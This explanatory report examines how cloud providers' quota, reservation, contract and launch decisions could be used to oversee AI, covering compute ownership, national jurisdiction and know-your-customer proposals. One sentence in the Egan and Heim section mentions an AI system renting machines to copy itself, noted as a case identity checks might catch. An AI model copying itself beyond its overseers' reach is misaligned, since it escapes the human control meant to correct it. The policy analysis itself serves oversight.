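# Overseeing AI through cloud providers' decisions to grant computing power

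## What happens when a customer asks a cloud provider for AI chips?

Cloud providers own large stocks of computers and rent them out over the internet. Many organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) depend on them, because AI chips are expensive and the buildings that house them are even more so. Providers decide who gets their chips, and some researchers and governments see that decision as an opportunity to oversee AI. A provider could identify the customer, ask what the chips are for, report the request to the authorities or refuse it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea at length. It uses the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing power, or compute, available for developing and running AI, including firms that mostly supply themselves.

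A provider decides in several steps. It opens an account, limits what the account may use, accepts a reservation or signs a contract, and then lets the machines start. "Admission layer" is a convenient name for these steps, not a legal category, and no single office or program inside a provider handles all of them.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google makes another kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which handles a narrower range of tasks. Manufacturers usually mount several chips in one machine, often eight. For example, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) equates 64 machines with 512 GPUs. A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that supplies these machines with power, cooling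 and fast network links. Data centres where companies build the most advanced AI hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, defines the two uses of these chips, training and inference. During training, an AI model learns to perform tasks from very large sets of text, images or other data. Inference means using the trained model on new material, for example to answer a question.

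The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. A thousand recent Nvidia GPUs, each sustaining a realistic 400 trillion operations a second in training, would need about eight years to do that much. A request for 1,000 chips is therefore small for a leading AI company, though large for a university or a start-up.

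### Four kinds of firm behind one request

The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They own the chips and run the account system, the billing and the software that assigns machines, so they can follow a direct customer's request from beginning to end.

Specialist AI clouds rent out little besides AI computing, often to a few very large customers. CoreWeave, an American specialist, had 43 data centres at the end of 2025, and according to its *2025 Annual Report*, nine of the ten leading model providers use it. A specialist knows its customers and its machines, but it may not own the building, in which case it rents space and power from a landlord and brings its own chips. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had $34 billion in scheduled payments on leases due to begin by 2028. The landlord knows its tenant and can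 read the electricity meter, but it handles no accounts or launch requests and has no dealings with the tenant's customers.

Resellers buy capacity from a provider and sell it on. The owner of the chips then has the reseller as its customer, while the reseller holds the names and payment details of the people using them. Ordinary software services can create a similar arrangement. GitLab's *Request quota limit increases for some of the quotas* records a request to Google to raise the limit on one small GPU model from 16 to 1,500. GitLab, which hosts software projects, wanted the chips for a service that runs jobs for its own customers, so Google had one applicant but an unknown number of users. Even a hyperscaler can be the middleman, since CoreWeave listed hyperscalers among its customers in results that Business Wire carried in February 2026.

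### Opening the account

Suppose a company wants 1,000 recent GPUs for four weeks and goes directly to a hyperscaler. It first opens an account by giving a name, contact details and a payment method. Software normally handles this step, and it can stop the application if the payment method fails a check. Passing the check shows little more than that the customer can pay. A legal duty to identify who is behind the account would require considerably more. Heim and colleagues note that the resulting billing record is the minimum every provider holds on a customer.

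Providers already treat new accounts cautiously for commercial reasons. Google Cloud may give free-trial accounts lower limits, and it raises most limits once the customer turns on billing. AWS may start a new or little-used account below its standard allowance.

### Raising the quota

That allowance is the quota, the maximum amount of a resource that an account can use at once. For AI chips it can be zero. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user adapting a Korean speech model described asking for a single GPU, which they expected to cost $35 to $140 a month. Software rejected the request even though billing was active. This is only one user's report, but it fits the providers' descriptions of a system for rationing scarce chips and guarding against unpaid bills.

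The company in the example has to ask for far more, and what it writes on the form depends on the provider. Google Cloud sets GPU quotas by chip model and region, and caps the total across all regions. AWS sets quotas for whole families of machines, measured in virtual processors, a unit of ordinary processor capacity. According to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips counts as 192 virtual processors, so 1,000 chips require a quota of 24,000. Once AWS has approved that quota, the customer can switch to another chip model in the same family without asking again. AWS advises customers to use the form's "use case description" field to list the machine types they intend to use and whether they will run in parallel, so a customer could follow that advice fully without revealing what it wants to build.

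Software handles most of these requests. Google Cloud considers how much of the resource is available, how long the customer has been with the company, and other criteria it keeps secret to prevent gaming. It passes some requests to human reviewers, who can consider special circumstances, and it may ask for payment in advance. Microsoft usually replies within minutes, and a customer whose request fails can take it to a support engineer. AWS often approves small increases automatically, while larger ones may need staff review, as AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* explains. Staff can take context into account and they give detailed feedback, whereas AWS's automated refusals don't include detailed reasons, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. At any of the three companies, a person would probably review a request to go from zero to 1,000 chips.

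Cloud providers thus routinely refuse requests at this step or grant only part of them. Each request also leaves a record. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* describes a record that includes the amount granted and, if that is less than the customer requested, an explanation.

### Reserving the chips

A quota allows a customer to use chips but doesn't guarantee that any will be available. Google Cloud warns that a customer with unused quota still cannot start a machine if the region has run out of them. Google offers no standard on-demand quota for its most powerful Nvidia chips, the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300. Customers get those chips by reserving them or by accepting machines that Google may take back at any time.

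AWS sells reservations for set dates, called Capacity Blocks, through a self-service page. The customer enters the machine type, the number of machines, the length of time, the earliest start and the latest end, but does not have to enter a purpose. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, each block can include up to 64 machines, and an organisation can have up to 256 across all its blocks on any date. At eight chips per machine, a thousand chips would take 125 machines, which fit into two blocks, and the limit for an organisation is 2,048 chips. Some regions and machine types do not offer the largest blocks, and there may be nothing free on the dates the company wants. If there is, the buyer gets immediate confirmation, according to AWS's *Find and purchase Capacity Blocks*. Machines in a block do not count towards the on-demand quota, so the company can skip the previous step, and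 a check built around the quota form would miss the purchase.

The main limit on who can get chips this way is ability to pay. Techstrong IT reported in January 2026 that the price of one type of AWS machine, with eight H200 chips, had risen to about $39.80 an hour in most regions. At that price, 125 machines cost about $5,000 an hour, or $3.3 million for four weeks. AWS charges the full amount up front. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the reservation stays in a "payment-pending" state until the money arrives, and AWS releases the chips if the payment fails.

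Google brings in a person sooner. According to Google Cloud, customers can reserve at most 80 machines (640 chips, at eight per machine) for up to 90 days through self-service, so the company in the example has to contact a sales account team. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* lists the information the team needs, including the machine type and number, the location, the start and end times, and which of the customer's projects will share the chips. Google accepts only even numbers of machines, so the order becomes 126 machines and 1,008 chips. Google's staff exercise their discretion in the conversation with the customer before they draft the reservation. The customer then checks and submits the draft, and approval follows within minutes. Google then automatically raises the project's quota if it is too low. Once Google begins to prepare the machines, the customer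 can no longer cancel and must pay whether or not it uses them.

This list has no field for purpose either, although an account manager is free to ask. However, Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* requires customers reserving either of two models of Google's own chips, called TPUs, to choose between "batch", for work such as training, and "serving", for work such as inference. Google uses the self-reported answer to decide how to reserve the capacity.

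### Negotiated contracts

Executives and lawyers negotiate the largest deals, rather than using a self-service quota form, and sometimes the deals are for chips not yet installed. In March 2025, OpenAI committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to the CoreWeave filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. By the end of 2025, CoreWeave had a backlog of $66.8 billion in contracted future revenue, up from $15 billion a year earlier, and its average contract length had grown from four years to five.

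People on both sides make the decision here, and they document it in far more detail than a web form does, with a named counterparty, a price, a delivery schedule and terms for default. The provider can refuse for any commercial reason until it signs. After that, refusing may be a breach unless the contract or the law allows it. The timing also makes oversight harder. CoreWeave's contracts generally start on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, so the grant of compute can come long before the first workload, when the customer itself may not know which models it will train.

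### Launching the machines

Once a customer has a quota, a reservation or a contract, its engineers or their software send a launch request. The provider's software checks, without human involvement, that the sender has permission, that the request stays within the limit and that machines are free. AWS rejects a launch that would take the account over its quota, and a customer with a Capacity Block must name the reservation it is using. Refused launches are also recorded, and Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot quota errors* directs customers to the entry in their audit logs.

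The public clouds publish little about what their software does next. The fullest description is of Borg, a system Google built for its own use. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, explain how it runs services such as Gmail and web search on groups of machines called cells. The median cell has about 10,000 machines. Google's staff submit jobs, each made up of one or more copies of a program, and state how much processor time, memory and disk each copy needs.

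Borg first decides whether to admit the job. Each user has a quota, which sets the maximum amount of each resource they can request at a given priority over a period that is typically months long. An example from the paper is 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority in one cell until the end of July. If *q* is the quota, *u* is what the user's other jobs have already claimed and *r* is the new request, the rule amounts to admitting the job only if *u* + *r* ≤ *q* for every resource. Borg rejects a job that fails this test as soon as the user submits it.

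An admitted job joins a queue, which a second program, the scheduler, works through from high priority to low. For each task, the scheduler finds machines with the right features and enough room, counting space it could take from less important work as free. It then scores those machines and picks one. Machines score higher if they already hold the software the task needs or if using them would disrupt few other tasks, among other factors. If the chosen machine is too full, Borg stops lower-priority tasks until the new one fits. The median task started running about 25 seconds after submission.

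An admitted job may still not get a machine. Google gave every user unlimited quota at the lowest priority, so a job at that level could pass the first test and then wait indefinitely. At production priority, Google issued no more quota than the cell could supply, so a job within its quota would normally run.

Borg rejects requests that exceed a group's quota. Google sets those quotas beforehand, and Verma and colleagues treat that decision as part of planning physical capacity, outside Borg. A government that wanted a say in who receives compute would therefore have to look at how quotas are set. Borg has no outside customers, but Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should also cover AI companies that supply their own compute. Borg shows that such a company can control its own staff's access to compute much as a cloud provider controls its customers' access.

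The paper is more than ten years old and predates the present demand for AI chips, so its details may no longer hold even at Google. Public clouds' current rules still distinguish between a limit on how much a customer can use and a place to run. Customers who rent a large cluster also commonly run their own scheduler, so the provider chooses which machines they get and they decide how to divide those machines among their jobs. This doesn't settle how much the provider can infer about the jobs.

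### Metering and billing

Software measures the machines' use from the moment they start. AWS charges for on-demand machines by the second, with a minimum of one minute. Customers pay for a Capacity Block in advance, but AWS still itemises the used and unused time and ties both to the reservation's identifier. Borg keeps similar records even though its users are Google's own staff. It stores every job submission and detailed figures on what each task consumed, and Google uses these records for internal charging, tracing faults and planning.

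A provider can still act at the billing stage, for example by suspending the account of a customer who does not pay, but the customer has already had access to the chips for some time. The bill shows which account was charged, the type of machine, its location and the number of hours. If the account belongs to a reseller, the name of the person who used the chips is in the reseller's records.

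## Why check AI at the cloud, and how much AI compute passes through one?

Cloud providers already ration chips, turn customers away and keep records for commercial reasons. Using those decisions to oversee AI makes sense only if compute is a good thing to oversee. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it is, because advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, outsiders can detect and count it, whoever holds it can withhold it, and few firms supply it. A check at the cloud also depends on developers getting their compute from someone else, and some do not.

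### Why compute is easier to oversee than data or algorithms

The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues. Developers keep buying more because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task (such as predicting the next word) falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

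The link between compute and danger is even looser. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like OpenAI's GPT-4 took. A check on large requests would miss a dangerous specialist model of that size. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield answer that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers with a lot of compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. That is a good reason to watch those developers, but if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, more and more others will reach it with requests too small to attract attention.

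Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and networking. A building that uses that much power needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up in satellite images. But an outside observer can't tell which models its occupants are training, or whether they are doing AI at all. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding out would require the data centre's owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines. A government would therefore still need the provider's help even if it knew where every large data centre was.

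Chips can also be counted, and their speeds are published, so a regulator can set numerical rules for them. Two customers cannot use the same chip at the same time, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file that people can copy. Withholding compute can prevent a developer from training a model, but once the developer has published it, anyone with enough chips can run it.

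Single companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPU design above 90%. That figure overstates Nvidia's position in AI compute today. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's TPUs supply almost a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

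### What a provider could do

Heim and colleagues describe four possible roles for cloud providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They present these as a conceptual model, not a finished policy. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse to board some of them.

As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model and data from theft. It guards its data centers, updates the machines' basic software and keeps customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures, together with the customer's own precautions, are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-funded, persistent ones. This role has the least to do with granting compute, since most of the work comes after the customer starts using the cloud.

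As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who used how much compute and when. In many cases the provider would share these records only if the law required it, for example when investigators want to know who built a model involved in an accident. Governments could also use anonymous totals to see how compute use is changing. Heim and colleagues rate this role as highly feasible because providers already collect most of the information.

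Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to check whether what the customer says is true. It might confirm the customer's identity, or compare how the customer uses the machines with its stated plans. If a developer says it will train several small models, which the law exempts, the provider could look for signs that the developer is instead training one large model, which it would have to report. The provider could also refuse to release the chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

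A provider acting as an enforcer can refuse compute, reduce it, slow it down or cut it off. Providers already suspend accounts, so Heim and colleagues consider enforcement against a whole account highly feasible. A provider cannot currently stop one model within an account without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also want enforcement kept separate from verification. For example, a provider might cut off a customer because of intelligence from the police, while a violation the provider finds itself might lead to a fine instead.

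Enforcement is possible because a rented chip never leaves the provider's control. The customer sends instructions over a network, and the provider can stop accepting them. A company usually can't disable a chip it has sold and shipped, so a government that changes its mind about the buyer has to find the chip and seize it. Cutting off a rental stops further computation, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied elsewhere.

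### Exports, developers and users

Governments can also control AI through chip exports, duties on developers or checks on the people who use finished models.

An export control covers chips whether the buyer will rent them out or use them itself, while a check on cloud customers covers only rented chips. But under an export control, the government makes one decision for all the work those chips will do. Export controls are also difficult to enforce. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers and others shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Controlling exports to a country also doesn't by itself stop a company there from renting the same chips somewhere else. A cloud provider can distinguish between customers and change its decision later. Heim and colleagues call this a more precise instrument, which is fair as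 long as the provider knows who its customers are.

Rules for developers apply to the people who know most about a model, including its purpose, test results and safeguards, and they apply whether the developer rents or owns its chips. But regulators often have to rely on what developers report about themselves. A cloud provider gives regulators a second source and might notice a large training run that nobody reported, but it knows too little about a model to judge whether it is safe. Heim and colleagues therefore propose checks at the cloud provider as an addition to rules for developers.

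Checks on users come closest to the harm. A company that runs its own model can see what people ask for and block them. This stops working once the developer publishes the model for others to run. Checks on users can also be broad. In 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for users worldwide, according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*. The order targeted a class of users but also affected organisations in allied countries, according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. One of them was reportedly the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. A government can thus withdraw access to hosted models as well as to compute, and either may affect people it did not target.

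Heim, Anderljung and Belfield think penalties after the fact are probably enough for many of AI's harms, especially misuse. They reserve checks beforehand for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. On that view, a cloud check should concentrate on the largest customers and leave out most requests for chips, including the one for a single GPU for a Korean speech model.

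### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 16 million were running, because installation takes time.

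Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. A law that bound the five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute.

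The share of the world's AI compute that passes through a cloud could reasonably be somewhat above or below half, and nobody outside the companies can say more exactly. Meta owns more than a tenth of the total and has no cloud business. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, and part of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Excluding Meta's share and the other half of Google's reduces the five companies' 71% of the world total to somewhat under half. Amazon and Microsoft also keep some chips for their own use, which would lower the figure further, but Epoch AI doesn't know how many. Counting specialist clouds and other smaller providers would raise it.

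The specialist providers are probably the most important owners after the largest companies. CoreWeave is the biggest, with 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity, and dozens of others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Their growth has not reduced the largest companies' share, but it makes the whole market harder to cover. A customer that one provider refuses can try many others, so a rule that bound only the five largest would leave an obvious gap.

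### Which leading developers rent

The next question is whether the compute that matters most for safety is rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table combines those estimates with Epoch AI's account of where the developers got it.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source at the end of 2025 |
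|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company, Meta, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

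OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Together they account for about 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table, or 48%. The intervals are wide, but it is fairly safe to say that a large part of the compute behind the most advanced AI depends on another company's agreement. Another large part is supplied internally, as when Google DeepMind gets chips from its parent company. If a government extended the rules to internal supply, as Heim and colleagues propose, the company would be checking itself, and the regulator would lose the independent second source that makes oversight through the cloud attractive.

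A developer can move from one group to the other with a single contract. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, originally used its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. The deal turned chips that no cloud check would have covered into chips rented from a competitor. Developers could also move the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026.

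Deals of this size make it very easy to identify the customer. Amazon already knows that Anthropic is the customer at Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But such large deals make it much harder to learn about a particular model, because a provider that approves a whole site approves all the training and inference done there. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and development and inference, and Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If a government wants to know about each large training run, the developer or the provider will have to report again after the check at the time of the contract.

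Some inference involves no grant of computing power to a developer. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developer may have no operational control over the machines, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Including or excluding this compute changes the estimates for the two developers by around 10–25%. Because the provider runs the model itself, a rule about customers' requests for chips would miss this inference unless it also covered the provider's own services.

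The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest likely went to smaller developers, people running freely available models, and uses such as biology, robotics and choosing which posts and ads to show on social media. A provider that questioned every large customer would spend much of its time on companies with no plans to build a leading model. The five developers' share may grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

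### Which countries could use the check

A government can claim authority over a cloud provider because the data centre is on its territory or because the company is domestic. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped where governments could claim authority based on territory. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer pages of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose to run their work in. They also recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the chips.

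The researchers sorted the countries by their best chip. The United States, China and 15 others had the A100 from 2020 or the H100 from 2023, which are suitable for training advanced models. The researchers call these 17 countries, nearly all of them rich, the "Compute North". Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to inference. Everywhere else was a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips from the six providers. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the other was in the Netherlands.

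A country in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit before they start training at a local data centre. Countries in the Compute South could do little about training, but they could decide which finished models may run on their territory. The researchers' interviews suggest that, for a small country, power over where models run may be more secure than power over training. Developers can usually train in the United States without much loss of performance, so they can avoid local rules they dislike. Inference is harder to move, because services such as voice assistants work better when the machines are close to their users.

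The researchers acknowledge a serious limitation of their census: it counts a region with a handful of GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands, because providers keep the numbers secret. The 2023 count also left out TPUs, specialist clouds and private sites. The census is better evidence of where an ordinary customer can rent AI chips than of where the leading developers train. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method, but its data still lack chip numbers and do not yet include CoreWeave or Oracle.

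Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), added three European providers and asked who owned the data centres as well as where they were. They counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The European Union had 27 AI regions, the United States 26 and China 22. But American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, as The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports. At least 21 of the EU's 27 AI regions therefore belonged to foreign providers.

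American companies' presence abroad gives Washington a second route. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these included many of the most expensive and made up 48% of the total value. The estimate is rough because value is only a stand-in for computing power and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. They also counted firms that run a building without renting out the machines in it as operators, and these firms have no requests for compute to approve. Even so, the United States could probably use its own companies to reach many chips that are already abroad, which an export control on new sales cannot do.

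Other governments may resist. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-European providers away from sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. If European customers moved to European providers, some control over their requests would shift from the United States to the EU.

For now the United States is in by far the strongest position to check AI through cloud providers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that the country has about half of the world's data centre capacity, and the main cloud providers for OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The United States could reach those two developers through their providers, but it would need a rule on internal use to reach most of what Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do. It could also reach a Chinese developer that rents from an American company in a third country,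 but not one that uses Chinese-owned chips at home. China has comparable power over Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, but far fewer chips. European governments can set conditions for data centres in their countries, but these would mostly apply to American firms, and developers could train elsewhere. Most other countries have no AI cloud region from the nine providers in the 2025 census. Brazil has the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa, so other governments on those continents would have to rely on checks that other countries choose to make.

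## What would a know-your-customer scheme for compute require?

A cloud provider that takes an order for thousands of chips knows which company will pay for them, but it may not know who owns that company or what it plans to do. Banks lacked similar information until governments required them to investigate their customers. Most proposals for checking who gets AI compute copy those requirements, known as know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

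### How banks check their customers

KYC has roots in old common-law duties. It became prominent in the 1990s and 2000s, when governments used it against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a paper from Vanderbilt University. US law now requires a bank to identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, to find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The US Treasury counts as a beneficial owner anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, or who directly or indirectly owns or controls at least 25% of it. Someone who owns a holding company that owns the customer therefore counts, even if their name doesn't appear in the customer's documents.

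The bank also rates each customer's risk and investigates the riskier ones more thoroughly. It continues to monitor customers after opening their accounts, and it reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury agency that serves as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit.

Cloud providers could copy banks' identity checks almost unchanged, but monitoring would be harder to copy. A bank can see the size of a payment and who receives it, which is much of what a money-laundering investigator needs. A cloud provider's billing records are much weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

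### Egan and Heim's proposal

In October 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were before renting them AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government impose one for the largest requests. They worried that organisations linked to China's military could rent chips they could not legally buy, and that developers could train dangerous models without the government knowing.

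The scheme would cover any provider with enough chips for a customer to exceed a compute threshold, which in 2023 meant a few companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Egan and Heim would allow the scheme to expand to hardware sellers and companies that use their own chips, but call for more research on both.

Customers would have to complete the checks before their total FLOP reached a set threshold. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate FLOP from a bill without looking at the customer's work. Egan and Heim suggest starting the threshold at the level of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and having the government review it regularly. Providers would usually know from the contract that a customer would cross it. Otherwise they would keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached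 it without completing the checks.

A company over the threshold would give the provider its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and each beneficial owner, the provider would collect the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would check these against official registries at home and abroad. The company would also describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. If it planned to sublet the chips, the provider would look into the subtenants.

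Most companies have already given their bank this kind of information about identity and ownership, so Egan and Heim expect it to be easy to collect. They are less confident about establishing the customer's purpose, because training and large-scale inference both take a lot of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" machines designed so that the provider cannot see the customer's data. Egan and Heim would have providers compare the stated purpose with facts already in the order, such as the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, and question the customer if the two don't match. They don't want providers to read customers' code or data, even where that is possible.

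The provider would keep a record of every decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold, but it would not send the government a file on every customer. It would report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include:

- an entry on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US exports
- owners, managers, internet addresses or large data transfers that link the customer to a country of concern
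- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

Some of these signs are very broad. A manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern could be enough to flag a customer, and the last sign would also apply to any honest company that tried to overtake the leaders. Egan and Heim offer the list as a starting point for consultation.

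Reports would go to a new unit in the Department of Commerce. The unit could order a provider to pause or stop service, impose penalties, carry out spot checks and perhaps reward employees who reported violations. Other laws would determine which customers a provider had to refuse. Egan and Heim recommend an export rule requiring a licence to give companies on the Entity List compute above the threshold. If safety practices became compulsory, the provider could also ask for confirmation that a customer followed them before granting access to the chips. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that the identity check might also help against an AI system trying to rent machines on which to copy itself, because the system would have to pass as a legal entity.

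Egan and Heim want the government to design the scheme with the providers, because the companies understand their ordering systems and customers far better than officials do. Since this also gives the companies influence over their own regulator, Egan and Heim would include independent AI researchers and foreign governments with experience of AI regulation. The government and providers would need to work out how to spot a customer that splits its order among several providers. Competitors that share customer information may break US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim propose asking the authorities for guidance on what providers may share. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, could help because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

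### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, adapts KYC into three duties: to know the cloud, the customers and the content. Microsoft abbreviates these to KY3C.

Under the "know the cloud" part of Microsoft's plan, developers of highly capable models would have to use data centres whose operators held a government licence. To get one, operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. Developers could run their own data centres on the same terms, so the plan covers computing power that developers supply to themselves, which Egan and Heim leave for later. Microsoft could probably get such a licence more easily than a small provider could.

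The duty to know the customers covers people who use a finished model, at least for sensitive uses. BlueDot Impact, which publishes explainers on AI safety, treats checks on these users as separate from checks on developers who rent chips. Microsoft leaves open whether the data centre's operator or someone else should collect and keep the users' details. The duty to know the content means labelling AI-generated material for the public and does not apply to requests for chips.

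Under the plan, the operator could also help confirm that a developer had the licences it needed. It might report any use of compute large enough to be a big training run. The developer would already have had to announce such a run to the regulator, which could then compare the two reports.

Microsoft accepts a compute threshold at first but wants to replace it with one based on what a model can do. A capability threshold might identify dangerous models better, but a provider can't apply it when a customer orders compute, because the model doesn't exist yet.

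### Enforcing export controls through the cloud

Export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through the cloud, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (December 2023), Heim and Egan applied their proposal to this gap in the controls and advised the Commerce Department not to ban such rentals outright. They argued that a ban would push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own alternatives, whereas a provider can end a rental as soon as a risk appears.

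The proposal used the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. By the proposal's estimate, a training run of that size would take at least 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million, which put the threshold above every model that existed then. Providers would refuse compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List. A listed company could therefore still rent almost 48,000 H100s for 60 days, unless another rule stopped it.

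Heim and Egan would have the Commerce Department collect figures from providers every six months on how much compute they had contracted to each region, to track activity below the threshold. A sharp rise in compute contracted to China might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending small ones abroad to free chips at home for training. Providers would also have to share information about customers approaching the threshold, which the October paper had only suggested.

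### Changes in the designs of 2025 and 2026

*How to Regulate the Cloud* proposes identity checks that do not depend on whether a customer is training AI. It asks Congress to have the Commerce Department complete a 2024 rule requiring providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. The rule's duty to report the training of large models would be dropped, because civil society groups had objected that it did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Without a compute threshold, nobody would have to measure compute, but the checks would cover even foreign customers who rent a single machine and would do little about American developers.

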